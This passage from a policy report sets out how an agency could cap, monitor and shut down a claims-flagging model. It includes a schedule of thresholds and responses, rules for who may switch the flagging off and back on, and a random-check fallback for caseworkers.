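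A better condition limits the flags to the number that staff can check properly. With one caseworker, the agency would raise the score needed for a flag until the model flagged about 3,000 claims a year. The model would miss more claims that need checking, which would cost the agency money, but the false positive rate could not rise in either group, because a higher cutoff only removes flags. Claimants would still get a fair review despite the loss of staff.

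The CIO should also review the authorization after a large staff cut, since NIST includes it among the changes to monitor. If the agency wanted to drop all oversight, its Chief AI Officer would have to sign a waiver and publish the reason where the law allows. A shortage of caseworkers might qualify as an impediment to critical operations, but the officer would have to defend that reason under their own name.

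### A monitoring and shutdown schedule for the claims model

For the region's 20,000 claims a year, the CIO and the director of claims could attach this schedule to the authorization:

| Measure | Who checks it, and when | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | System owner, every night, with 200 old claims | Any changed score | Flagging goes off before the next working day; the CIO and director decide what to retest |
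| Number of flags | Program office, weekly | 50% above the average of the past three months | Independent reviewer looks for the cause within two working days |
| Wrong flags for people with several jobs | Independent reviewer, after three months | 42 among about 800 sound claims | Flagging goes off within one working day |
| Wrongful denials | Independent reviewer, within five working days of each denial that follows a flag | 10 in a quarter or 21 in a year | Flagging goes off the same day |
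| Fairness limits | Independent reviewer, every 12 months and after retraining | The limits in the fairness clause | Flagging stays off until a changed model passes |
| Human checks | Program office, monthly; test claims every six months | More flags than staff can check at half an hour each, or under 90% of wrongly flagged test claims cleared | Fewer flags from the next week; new training within 20 working days, or flagging goes off |
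| Security weaknesses | System owner, in a monthly report | An urgent weakness still open after its repair date | CIO decides within five working days |
| Status under OMB's rules | Chief AI Officer, before any change | A waiver, a determination or a return to pilot | CIO hears 10 working days ahead; the terms stay in force |
| End date | CIO and director, starting 60 days before | No new signatures after 12 months | Flagging goes off |

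The limit of 1 wrongful denial per 1,000 claims allows about five in a quarter. A model exactly at the limit would have ten or more in about 3% of quarters, so ten in a quarter is good evidence of a real problem. The yearly figure of 21 is one more than the limit permits.

The system owner should be able to turn the flagging off without asking anyone. Turning it back on should require the CIO's decision and an updated impact assessment signed by the director, because a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. Staff should practice the shutdown before launch and every six months. The rest of the claims system keeps running under its authorization.

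On the day of a shutdown, the agency releases every payment held only because of a flag, unless a caseworker has already recorded a specific problem or the law forbids payment. It then reviews the flagged claims it has denied since the model last passed a test. If the model flags 6% of claims, a silent update affects about five flagged claims if it is caught overnight and about 300 if it goes unnoticed for three months.

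Caseworkers also need a way to choose which claims to check without the model. Going back to instinct would bring back the old process and its wrongful denials, so the agency should check a random 6% instead. About 800 of the region's claims need checking each year. The model catches roughly 560 of them, while a random check would catch about 48, so around ten more a week would get through. But no group would face more checks than another, apart from chance, and the results would give the agency a fair sample of claims for testing the next model.
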